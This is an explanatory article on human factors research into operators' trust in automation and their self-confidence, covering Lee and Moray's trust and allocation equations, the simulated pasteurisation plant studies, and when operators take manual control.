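# Trust, self-confidence and when operators take back manual control

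## Trust, self-confidence and the choice to take manual control

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person oversees it and can adjust the machine or take over. Pilots using an autopilot, officers on the bridge of a modern ship, and operators in power stations and food plants all work this way. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments to find out when people switch the automation off. Their best-known hypothesis is that people do so when their confidence in their own control exceeds their trust in the machine's.

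For example, an automatic controller in a processing plant is supposed to hold a feed pump's flow at a set rate, but for the past few minutes the reading has dropped slightly below the target, recovered, and dropped again. The operator can leave the controller on or set the pump by hand. If the drift grows, leaving the controller on may spoil the batch. Under manual control, the operator may hold the flow less steadily than the faulty controller does, and will have less attention for the rest of the plant. The operator has to choose before knowing which option would turn out better, and so has to judge both the controller's ability and their own.

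Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, described how automation changes the operator's job from controlling the process directly to managing a mixture of automatic and manual control. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the automation in control, and a takeover is the operator's own decision to move from automatic to manual. Some systems prompt the switch, as a partly automated car may do when it meets a road it cannot handle. We can infer less about the operator's judgement from such a switch because the system initiated it.

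### Trust as an attitude

People often treat trust and reliance as the same thing in everyday speech, and some researchers have too. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines, and describes several incompatible kinds of definition. Some researchers defined trust as an expectation about what another party will do. Others, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose definition is the most widely used, described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party's actions. A few defined it as the act of relying, or as the vulnerable position that relying puts a person in.

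Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Researchers usually measure trust by asking operators to rate it.

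The pump operator may have seen the controller recover twice (a belief), feel that it will cope (trust), mean to leave it on (an intention) and then leave it on (reliance). But one step does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust the controller but be too busy with an alarm elsewhere to take over. Lee and See also mention people who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. They conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. A log of switches between automatic and manual control is therefore an imperfect record of trust, and experimenters who want to know about trust have to ask operators about it.

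Operators base their trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation has done so far, such as how closely the controller has held the flow. Process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Operators can know the purpose before they have any information about performance, so their trust can be high or low before the automation has done anything. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for trusted its purpose highly from the start.

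Experience does not always correct an operator's initial level of trust. An operator can watch a pump controller work only while it is running the pump, so taking manual control also removes the evidence that might have restored trust. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop. If two operators have slightly different first impressions, one may use the automation, see it work and trust it more, while the other stays in manual control and trusts it less. Their later behaviour can look like a difference in taste or temperament even if it began with a small difference in expectations.

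### Self-confidence and calibration

In this research, self-confidence is the operator's current judgement of how well they can do the task by hand. It can change within a shift, for example after a few minutes of clumsy manual control. Psychologists also study self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a situation demands, and some measure it as a lasting trait that applies across tasks. An operator with high self-efficacy in that sense may still have little self-confidence with an unfamiliar pump. Lee and See report a study of a navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

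Operators can misjudge both the automation's ability and their own. Calibration is how closely their trust or self-confidence matches actual ability. Lee and See use the term for trust, where overtrust exceeds what the automation can do and distrust falls short of it. Self-confidence can also be poorly calibrated, as operators may overestimate or underestimate their manual skill.

Lee and See distinguish calibration from two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who gives nearly the same rating to an excellent controller and a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. An operator whose trust is highly specific trusts the drifting pump's controller less only while it drifts, and trusts the neighbouring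 controllers as much as before. If specificity is low, the operator trusts the whole plant less because of one bad pump, or keeps judging the pump by last year's record.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the resulting errors their standard names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but both terms describe how people use automation, which can have other causes.

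The grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* is a case of misuse. On 10 June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the cruise line, traces the error to a cable connection that separated about 52 minutes after departure, cutting the satellite-navigation receiver off from its antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it no longer corrected for wind, current and sea.

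The officers had several chances to notice. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time he expected one and did not confirm by eye that it was the right buoy. The second officer never sighted the next buoy, and he took no action when lookouts reported a flashing red light and, later, blue and white water ahead. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues.

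Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made the opposite error on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. An emergency injection system came on automatically to replace it. The operators cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared that the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit, was filling completely with water. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for extended periods and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the injection system would have prevented that damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced its flow.

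The commission made its finding before Parasuraman and Riley defined disuse, but the episode fits their definition because the operators held back automation that was doing what the plant needed. It is harder to describe as distrust, since the finding gives no sign that the operators thought the injection system worked badly. They had misread the state of the plant. A light on the control panel showed that a signal to close the relief valve had been sent, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, they also had no way to tell whether water covered the core. Their overreliance on the indicator helped lead them to rely too little on the safety system.

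### The confidence-versus-trust rule

The hypothesis about takeovers compares the two judgements directly. Under the confidence-versus-trust rule, an operator chooses manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust, and automatic control otherwise. Let T be the operator's trust in the controller and SC their self-confidence, both on the same rating scale. The prediction then depends on the sign of the difference:

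- T − SC < 0: manual control
- T − SC ≥ 0: automatic control

Suppose the pump operator begins a shift with trust at 8 out of 10 and self-confidence at 6. The difference is +2, so the controller stays on. The drift then lowers trust to 5, the difference becomes −1, and the rule predicts a takeover. It would also predict a takeover if trust had stayed at 8 and a run of good manual control had raised self-confidence to 9. Trust of 5 is not enough to predict a takeover, because an operator with self-confidence of 3 would leave the controller on. Lee found early evidence that both measures matter in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where trust and self-confidence together corresponded to operators' use of the automatic controllers.

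The rule allocates work sensibly when the operator has calibrated both judgements well, because the task then goes to whichever controller is better at it. With poor calibration, it can go to the worse one. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens that Lee and See describe, the automation reproduced the participants' own performance, so the two were equally good, but the participants had more confidence in themselves. Taking over for that reason would not have improved performance.

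The rule also simplifies by treating a gap of a tenth of a point like a gap of five points and by leaving out workload and the effort of switching. It assumes that control is either automatic or manual, but real automation often has many modes, and people can rely on it to varying degrees. A more important limitation for a machine that tries to learn from takeovers is that T and SC are only judgements about how well the controller or the operator would achieve a goal, and do not include what the operator wants that goal to be.

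### Reward learning

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs an account of what that person wants, and people can rarely write one down completely. Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate it from behaviour. A reward is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the person's own standards, so that a steady flow might score high and a spoiled batch very low. The learner cannot see these numbers. It sees actions, and it begins with a set of candidate rewards and a probability for each. It also needs a takeover model, an assumption about how probable a takeover would be if a given candidate were correct and the operator held given beliefs. Many models of this type make an action more probable the more the person expects to gain by it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then lets the learner work back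 from the action to the reward:

P(reward | takeover) ∝ P(takeover | reward, beliefs) × P(reward)

The left-hand side is the probability of a candidate reward after the learner observes a takeover, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose there are two candidate rewards for the pump operator. A strict operator minds every small departure from the target flow, while a tolerant one minds only a spoiled batch. The learner starts with a probability of 50% for each. It assumes the operator knows that the drift is small and harmless to the batch, and on that assumption it gives a strict operator an 80% chance of taking over and a tolerant one a 20% chance. When the operator takes over, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for strict and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for tolerant. Dividing 0.40 by their sum gives an 80% probability that the operator is strict. If the learner then tuned the controller, it would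 put heavy weight on removing small drifts.

That conclusion depends on what the learner assumed about the operator's beliefs. Suppose the operator wrongly takes the drift for the first sign of a complete breakdown. Even a tolerant operator would then have a reason to take over, and a learner that allowed for the error might put the chance of a takeover at 90% for a strict operator and 70% for a tolerant one. The same takeover would then raise the probability that the operator is strict from 50% to only about 56%. At Three Mile Island, a learner that watched the operators throttle the injection and assumed they understood the state of the reactor would have inferred that they preferred less cooling water, when they were trying to keep the plant safe.

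An operator may take over because leaving the automation on would actually lead to a result they consider bad, or because they are mistaken about the machine, the process or their own skill. The switch to manual looks the same in both cases, so what a learning system can conclude from it depends on how often each occurs and whether other evidence can distinguish them.

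## How operators' trust falls after faults and recovers

An operator's trust at the moment of a takeover depends partly on earlier events, such as a fault that has since cleared. To measure how long a fault affects trust, researchers need a task in which they can make a machine fail at a chosen time and ask operators to rate their trust before and after. Muir, Moray and Lee did this with a simulated pasteurisation plant, and later researchers have rebuilt the simulation to check their results.

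### The simulated pasteurisation plant

The pasteurisation plant is simulated on a computer. Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the version that Muir and Moray had used and described it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. (John Lee, a different researcher, also used a pasteurisation plant in his 1992 thesis.) Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat as finished product, cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burned, goes to waste.

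The operator runs the pump and the heater. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate for the pump. In automatic mode, a controller matches the pump's flow to the flow of milk entering the plant. The heater has no automatic mode in this version, so the operator always sets the steam's flow and temperature by hand. The score is the share of milk leaving the main vat that is successfully pasteurised. The operator also has to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if it runs empty.

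Experimenters can introduce a control fault, which changes how much milk the pump delivers for a given target, or a display fault, which changes the flow rate the operator reads on the screen. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump could deliver the target amount, a constant 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the target. The display could also be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong, which gave nine combinations. The operators knew that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective, but not what the problems were.

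After each run, operators rated their trust in the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high". They rated several related qualities the same way, including how predictable the pump was and how much they could rely on it.

Lee and Moray's version processed orange juice with two pumps and a heater, each of which operators could run automatically or by hand. Operators rated their trust from 1 to 10.

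### Muir's theory of trust in machines

Muir based her theory on two accounts of trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as the expectation that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will be technically competent at their jobs, and that those with a duty of care will put others' interests before their own. Muir applied all three expectations to machines and called them persistence, competence and responsibility. In the plant, a competent pump delivers the flow the operator asks for, and a responsible pump does the task it was designed to do in the system, such as maintaining the volume of milk.

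*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) presents the equation Muir proposed for combining these expectations. The equation gives each expectation its own weight and includes terms that multiply expectations together, so the importance of one can depend on another. For instance, an operator might give a controller little credit for competence after concluding that it was doing the wrong job.

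Muir adapted an account of how trust develops from Rempel and colleagues, who had studied close relationships. Early on, people trust a partner because the partner's behaviour is predictable. Later they see the partner as a dependable person, and eventually they have faith that the partner will be caring in situations neither has met before. For a machine, predictability is the consistency of its actions, dependability is how far operators can rely on it as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with future conditions. Muir predicted that operators' trust would rest first on predictability, then on dependability, then on faith. These qualities correspond roughly to the performance, process and purpose information that Lee and See later described.

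### Muir and Moray's experiments

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments with the plant in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the performance of the whole system. Operators could therefore give the automation a low trust rating when it hadn't lost any milk, because of a fault that might do harm later or that they simply took as a bad sign.

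According to Jieun Lee's account of the original results, trust tended to grow with experience when the pump worked properly or had a constant error, but not when the error was variable. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less, but can't do this when the error varies randomly, even if it is smaller on average.

Muir and Moray found that when operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other functions less, but this distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, the pump's errors had no significant effect on trust in the three-way valve. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust was specific enough to distinguish the pump from the valve, but not one function of the pump from another. A faulty display could therefore reduce trust in a pump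 even if its control was accurate.

Trust also correlated highly with use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the task by hand when they didn't. Because of the closed loop that Lee and See described, the correlation does not show how much of it came from trust affecting use.

Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. In the last experiment of John Lee's thesis, operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. Operators can act on distrust by monitoring the automation without taking over, so an operator who leaves a controller on may still be watching it closely for errors.

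Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the beginning, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir's theory had led her to expect. This may be because new operators have seen little of the machine's behaviour and so begin with a general expectation that it will cope.

### A replication with a different result

Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure and found neither order. Dependability predicted overall trust best throughout. According to Jieun Lee's thesis, twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions before facing the nine conditions. Three let the plant crash, leaving nine students for the analysis.

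The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each quality accounted for on its own at four points in the study. A value of 1 would mean that the quality accounted for all of the variation.

| Point in the study | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| After the first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
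| After the last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| After the condition with no errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability comes first in every row, though nine operators are few for ranking three qualities. After the first training session and after the condition with no errors, ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated that a regression could not cleanly separate them. The wording of the questions may have contributed to the result, because asking how far you can "count on the pump to do its job" is close to asking whether you trust it. Even so, Jieun Lee found dependability important again in a later study with engineering students, although faith predicted trust best when the students understood how the whole plant worked.

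The faults that reduced trust also differed between the replication and the original. In the replication, average trust fell from about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display to 75 with a variable display error, while control errors had no significant effect overall. Some participants could not identify the errors, and those who noticed that something was wrong could not tell control errors from display errors. The plant's default flow rate may have been lower than in the original, which could have made the faults harder to see. Operators' trust can only respond to faults they notice, so the lack of a significant effect from control errors does not show that these operators would have tolerated faults they recognised.

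The largest difference was in use of the automatic pump, which the operators left on for 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original study. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation between 1989 and 2018, and that the students found manual control difficult and had little confidence in it. Differences in culture and plant settings could also have contributed. Overall trust still correlated with time in automatic mode, but only moderately (0.31). Three operators used only the automatic pump and another three used only manual control, so changes in trust between conditions could not explain much of what those six did.

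### Lee and Moray's equation for trust

Lee and Moray (1992) followed trust from one trial to the next, because comparing average trust between conditions does not show how long a single fault affects it. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, the pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

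Lee and Moray first fitted a regression that predicted trust from the plant's current performance and the current fault. Both mattered, but an equation with only current values has no memory. Once a fault had cleared and output was back to normal, predicted trust would return to its old level at once. They then fitted a time-series equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give in this form:

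T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it.

- T is trust. The coefficient φ₁ sets how much of the last trial's trust carries over, which is the inertia of trust.
- P is performance, measured as the plant's total output divided by its total input. A₁ is the weight of current performance, and φ₂ scales the effect of the previous trial's performance.
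- F is the fault. A₂ is its weight, which is negative if faults reduce trust, and φ₃ scales the effect of a fault on the previous trial.
- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

An example with invented coefficients shows how the equation works. Let φ₁ = 0.6, A₁ = 3.2, φ₂ = 0.25, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0.25, with no random term. Performance is steady at 0.8, and F is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. Without faults, trust settles at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 × 0.8 + 3.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.

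If the pump has a fault on one trial and the operator keeps output unchanged, the carried-over trust and the performance terms still add up to 8, but the fault subtracts 2, so trust falls to 6. On the next trial the pump works normally. The carried-over trust is now only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, the performance terms add 3.2, and the previous trial's fault subtracts another 0.5, so trust rises only to 6.3. The last column of the table shows what happens when the same fault also reduces performance to 0.55 on the trial where it occurs.

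| Trial | Fault | Trust if output is unchanged | Trust if output falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | no | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | no | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | no | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | no | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | no | 7.8 | 7.7 |

If this operator's self-confidence stays at 7.2, then under the confidence-versus-trust rule the operator would use manual control on trials 2, 3 and 4, even if the fault had not affected output. The pump works properly on all three trials, so an observer who looked only at the plant's current state would see no reason for the operator to reject a sound controller.

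The real data showed a similar delay. John Lee reported that the effects of both transient and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray's equation models these effects using only one trial of explicit history. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain that Lee and Moray tried adding values from two trials back, but this did not improve the fit. Older faults still affect current trust, but only through their effect on trust in the previous trial. With φ₁ at 0.6, trust recovers 40% of the remaining loss on each further trial.

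Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to fighter pilots working with automated decision aids. They replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average of many trials, allowed faults of any size where Lee and Moray had used four fixed values, and added a term for danger. They based the longer history on their reading of the human factors literature rather than new measurements, so it is not evidence that pilots have longer memories than plant operators.

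### How completely trust recovers

In the run above, trust eventually returns to 8, but Lee and Moray's participants did not recover so completely. Jieun Lee describes their trust as lowest when a fault first appeared and then rising while the fault continued, but without reaching its previous level. The equation can reproduce this rise during a constant fault only if performance improves, as it might when operators learn to work around the problem. Because the equation is linear, a continuous fault has the same effect as a series of one-trial faults added together. If each of those would lower trust for several trials, their effects accumulate, and with the invented coefficients trust would sink towards 1.75 for as long as the fault and the level of output stayed the same.

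The equation also has no term for who was in control. P is the output of the whole plant, so a good trial raises predicted trust in the automation by the same amount whether the operator or the controller ran the pump. Operators may not credit an idle controller for work they did themselves, so trust may recover more slowly after a takeover than the equation predicts. More generally, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities, and that the equation applies only where researchers can define performance and faults as precisely as they could in the plant.

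Several driving studies found fuller recovery. In one by Kraus and colleagues (2019), which Jieun Lee summarises, a simulated car occasionally asked drivers to resume control because of a system failure. Trust dropped just after such a request but otherwise kept rising as the drivers gained experience without errors. These drivers got a warning and a clear task, while the plant's operators had to discover a fault themselves. Differences in the size of the fault, its timing and what people know about it may also explain why trust recovers fully in some studies and only partly in others.

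### Three regularities of trust over time

Later researchers looked for patterns that hold across tasks, and Yang and colleagues list three. Trust is continuous, meaning that its present level depends on its level a moment before. Failures change trust more than successes do, which the researchers call negativity bias. An average person's trust also stabilises with repeated use of the same automation.

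Early evidence for the negativity bias came from experiments in which failures were rare. Lee and Moray's participants met two faults in 50 experimental trials, and Manzey and colleagues used one or two failures among about 20 successes. Failures in those studies may have had a large effect only because they were surprising. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 people and an automated aid that failed much more often, giving correct recommendations 70%, 80% or 90% of the time depending on the group. Participants first studied a series of pictures. On each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. After each trial, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

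On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. It therefore took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for one error. Errors had the larger effect even though they were common, so surprise alone cannot explain the difference. By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the least reliable aid and 81.6 in the group with the most reliable one.

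The size of each change in trust also depended on whether participants' own first and final answers were right. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave a wrong recommendation, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. These participants made the final choice on every trial and never handed over a continuing process, so the sizes of the changes may not carry over to supervisory control.

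Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around the three regularities. It represents trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. These numbers can be read as running totals of good and bad experience, and average trust is the good total divided by the sum of both.

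Suppose an operator starts with a good total of 8 and a bad total of 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. If a success adds 1 to the good total and a failure adds 3 to the bad one, a success raises trust to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.62. After much more experience, with totals of 80 and 20, trust is again 0.80, but a failure lowers it only to 0.78. Because the totals carry over between trials, each new event matters less as experience accumulates. A model with these fixed weights would have trouble explaining the first fault in Lee and Moray's study, however, because trust fell sharply even though the previous 25 trials had no faults. Trust stabilises when automation keeps performing as it did before, but an operator may take a sudden fault as a sign that the machine has changed.

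*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) keeps the linear form of Lee and Moray's equation but switches between several sets of coefficients. For example, trust might move 10% of the way to its new level after a good trial and 40% after a bad one, so it falls faster than it recovers. Each set is as easy to interpret as a single linear equation. The coefficients also differ between supervisors, so two people who have seen the same faults can reach different levels of trust and take different amounts of time to recover.

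## The rule that self-confidence above trust leads to manual control

In their 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray found that trust alone did not explain which operators chose manual control, so they then asked operators how confident they were in running the plant by hand.

### Why trust alone was not enough

The faults in the 1992 experiment help explain the problem. Moray later told Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with a random variation around the flow the operator had requested. The average errors were 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. With a 20% error and a setting of 14, for example, the pump might deliver 11.2 or 16.8. On this description, the fault was in the pump's response to its setting, so the pump would still have been faulty under manual control.

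An operator who rated trust at 4 out of 10 therefore had a reason to be unhappy with the pump, but not necessarily to control it by hand. Manual control was better only if the operator could correct the errors better than the automatic controller did. An operator who had learned to anticipate the pump might expect to do this, while one who had struggled with it in training might not. If both gave the same trust rating, a prediction based only on trust would be wrong about one of them.

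The rule is consistent with the high correlation between trust and use that Muir and Moray found. If self-confidence hardly varies, the difference between trust and self-confidence depends mostly on trust, so trust alone predicts use well. It predicts use less well when operators differ in self-confidence or when their self-confidence changes as they practise. Lee and Moray's participants were inexperienced and still finding out how well they could run the plant.

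According to *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023), Lee and Moray found that the use of automatic control correlated strongly with the difference between trust and self-confidence, and in 1994 they extended their trust equation to predict use from that difference. The rule that self-confidence above trust leads to manual control comes from their 1994 paper, which has the same title as Lee's thesis.

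### The four experiments in Lee's thesis

Lee ran four experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant. The first tracked the lasting effects of faults on trust but did not establish how those effects influenced the choice between automatic and manual control.

For the second experiment, Lee fitted an equation relating operators' use of three automatic controllers to their trust and self-confidence ratings, their past use and their general leaning towards manual or automatic control. The equation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller.

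In the third experiment, Lee repeated the test under different fault conditions and found that the same type of equation still described operators' use of the automation. The leanings he had estimated from their behaviour also corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. This match suggests that the model's separate constant for each operator reflected something real about that person. Without that evidence, the constants could have been merely absorbing unexplained differences between people, as such constants always can.

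The fourth experiment examined the information operators used to run the plant. Lee found that they checked untrusted automation more often. He also analysed the order of the checks, using the probability that an operator who had just looked at one item would look next at another, and found that certain patterns were associated with poor performance. The number of checks therefore doesn't fully describe how operators monitor a controller, since two people can make the same number in a more or less useful order.

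### Faults in automatic and manual control

To test the rule properly, an experimenter needs to change trust and self-confidence separately. A fault that affects only automatic control should lower trust and push operators towards manual control, while one that affects only manual control should lower self-confidence and push them towards the automation, even though the automation has not improved.

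See studied faults in both automatic and manual control in a 2002 experiment with a simulated orange juice plant. Gao and Lee (2006) describe the design in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Twenty-four people each completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. The first day had six trials without faults. The second and third days each began with six more normal trials, followed by ten with faults in either automatic or manual control. The faults grew larger over those ten trials. Half the operators met the automatic faults first and half met the manual faults first, so that practice would not favour either mode. Some operators also heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise.

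When automatic control became faulty, some operators switched to manual control, and more did so as the fault grew. Each trial started in automatic mode, so everyone had a chance to see how well the automation was working. Operators could discover a manual fault only by taking over, so such a fault could make the automation the better choice without affecting the self-confidence of an operator who never tried manual control. The rule depends on what operators believe they can do, and this design gave them less opportunity to correct a mistaken belief about themselves than one about the automation.

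### The allocation equation

The simple form of the rule gives one of two answers, automatic or manual. Lee and Moray's equation instead predicts the percentage of a trial that an operator spends in automatic control. Williams and colleagues give it in this form, with the symbols slightly simplified:

Auto(t) = φ₁Auto(t−1) + A₁[T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂B + a(t)

As in the trust equation, t is the current trial and t−1 the one before.

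- Auto is the percentage of automatic control. The coefficient φ₁ sets how strongly present use depends on use in the previous trial, which is the inertia of reliance.
- T − SC is the operator's trust minus their self-confidence. A₁ is its weight, so a larger A₁ means that use responds more strongly to the same change in the ratings.
- B is individual bias, the operator's stable leaning towards manual or automatic control. A₂ is its weight.
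- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain. Williams and colleagues describe it as normally distributed, which makes small departures more common than large ones.

In this account, trust carries over from trial to trial, so an old fault can still affect T. The carry-over coefficient in Lee and Moray's fitted trust equation was 0.57. Use also carries over, through φ₁, so an operator may stay in manual control for a while even after T − SC has returned to its old value.

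Individual bias is separate from trust because people who judge automation equally capable can still use it differently. One operator may like to keep busy, while another may prefer to supervise. The equation includes only the size and direction of this bias, not the reason for it. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that the use of automation is hard to predict because of large individual differences and interactions between factors such as trust, workload and risk.

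The sign of the bias term's weight depends on how researchers define the bias. Williams and colleagues define it as a bias towards manual operation, so a stronger bias should reduce automatic control and the weight should be negative. Raeth and Reising define it as the operator's general acceptance of automation, which makes the weight positive. They also require the weights to add up to 1 and draw the random term from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely. These choices affect the coefficients, so those from one version cannot simply be used in the other.

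Both versions give trust and self-confidence the same weight, so a one-point rise in trust has the same effect as a one-point fall in self-confidence. Raeth and Reising point out that the two may not balance and suggest trying separate weights. For example, an operator might react strongly to a loss of trust but hardly at all to a gain in manual skill. Using the same weight also assumes that a point on the trust scale means the same to an operator as a point on the self-confidence scale.

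### What the share of variance shows

The equation's fit of 60.9% to 86.5% measures how closely its predictions followed the changes in use, compared with a forecast that always gives the average level of use. The equation's squared errors added up to 39.1% of that forecast's at the lowest fit and 13.5% at the highest.

The model that explained 60.9% to 86.5% of operators' choices included past use as a predictor, so those percentages can't be attributed to trust and self-confidence alone. People who use a controller on one trial will often use it on the next, whatever the reason. A forecast that repeats the last trial can therefore be accurate without any information about trust or self-confidence.

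A hypothetical operator completes 50 trials, the first 25 in automatic control and the last 25 in manual. A forecast that each trial will use the same mode as the one before is wrong only once, at the switch, and accounts for about 92% of the variance over the 49 trials that have a previous trial. If the operator divides the trials equally between the modes but switches five times, the same forecast still accounts for about 59%. The forecast misses every switch, and those trials matter most for a theory of takeovers, but the score barely reflects these misses when switches are rare.

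Stable differences between people can also raise the figure. If one operator always uses automatic control and another always uses manual, a separate bias for each operator predicts their behaviour perfectly. In the Japanese replication of Muir and Moray's study, six of the nine operators used either automatic control or manual control all the time.

Researchers can measure what trust and self-confidence add by fitting the equation with and without T − SC and comparing the errors. They can also look only at the trials on which operators changed mode. The first comparison may understate the importance of the two ratings. An operator who took over five trials ago because trust had collapsed may still be in manual control, and past use will account for much of the current choice in the equation, although low trust caused the original switch.

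The choice between manual and automatic control may also have affected the ratings that are supposed to predict it. In the 1992 experiment, as Yang and colleagues describe it, participants rated their trust after each trial. If the later experiments followed the same order, the T and SC in the equation were measured after the choice. Operators who had just controlled the plant well by hand might have rated their self-confidence higher as a result, which would partly explain why the ratings and the choice agree.

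The third experiment is better evidence for the equation than how well it fit the original data, because a model that only fit accidents of one set of trials would be less likely to describe use of the automation under new faults. But inertia and stable bias could also carry over from one experiment to another. The separate finding that use correlated strongly with trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) supports the rule more directly, although in at least one later study people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves.

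### Two operators with the same ratings

An example with invented coefficients shows how much the other terms can matter. Suppose φ₁ = 0.5, A₁ = 10 and A₂ = 1, with no random variation. Bias is in percentage points, and higher values mean a stronger leaning towards automatic control. A bias of 25 is neutral here, because an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence would settle at 50% automatic control.

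Operator A has a bias of 35 and used automatic control for the whole of the last trial. Operator B has a bias of 15 and used manual control throughout. Both now rate their trust at 6 and their self-confidence at 7, so T − SC is −1 for each, and the simple rule predicts manual control for both. The equation gives:

- Operator A: 0.5 × 100 + 10 × (−1) + 35 = 75% automatic
- Operator B: 0.5 × 0 + 10 × (−1) + 15 = 5% automatic

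Exchanging their histories separates the effect of past use from the effect of bias.

| Last trial | Operator A (bias 35) | Operator B (bias 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 75% | 55% |
| Fully manual | 25% | 5% |

On this trial, past use accounts for 50 points of the difference between A and B, and bias for 20. Over more trials, bias comes to matter more. If the ratings stay the same, A's predicted use falls from 75% to 62.5%, then 56.25%, and approaches 50%, while B's rises slowly from 5% towards 10%. The effect of the starting mode halves on each trial, but the difference in bias acts on every trial, so the gap between the operators approaches 40 points.

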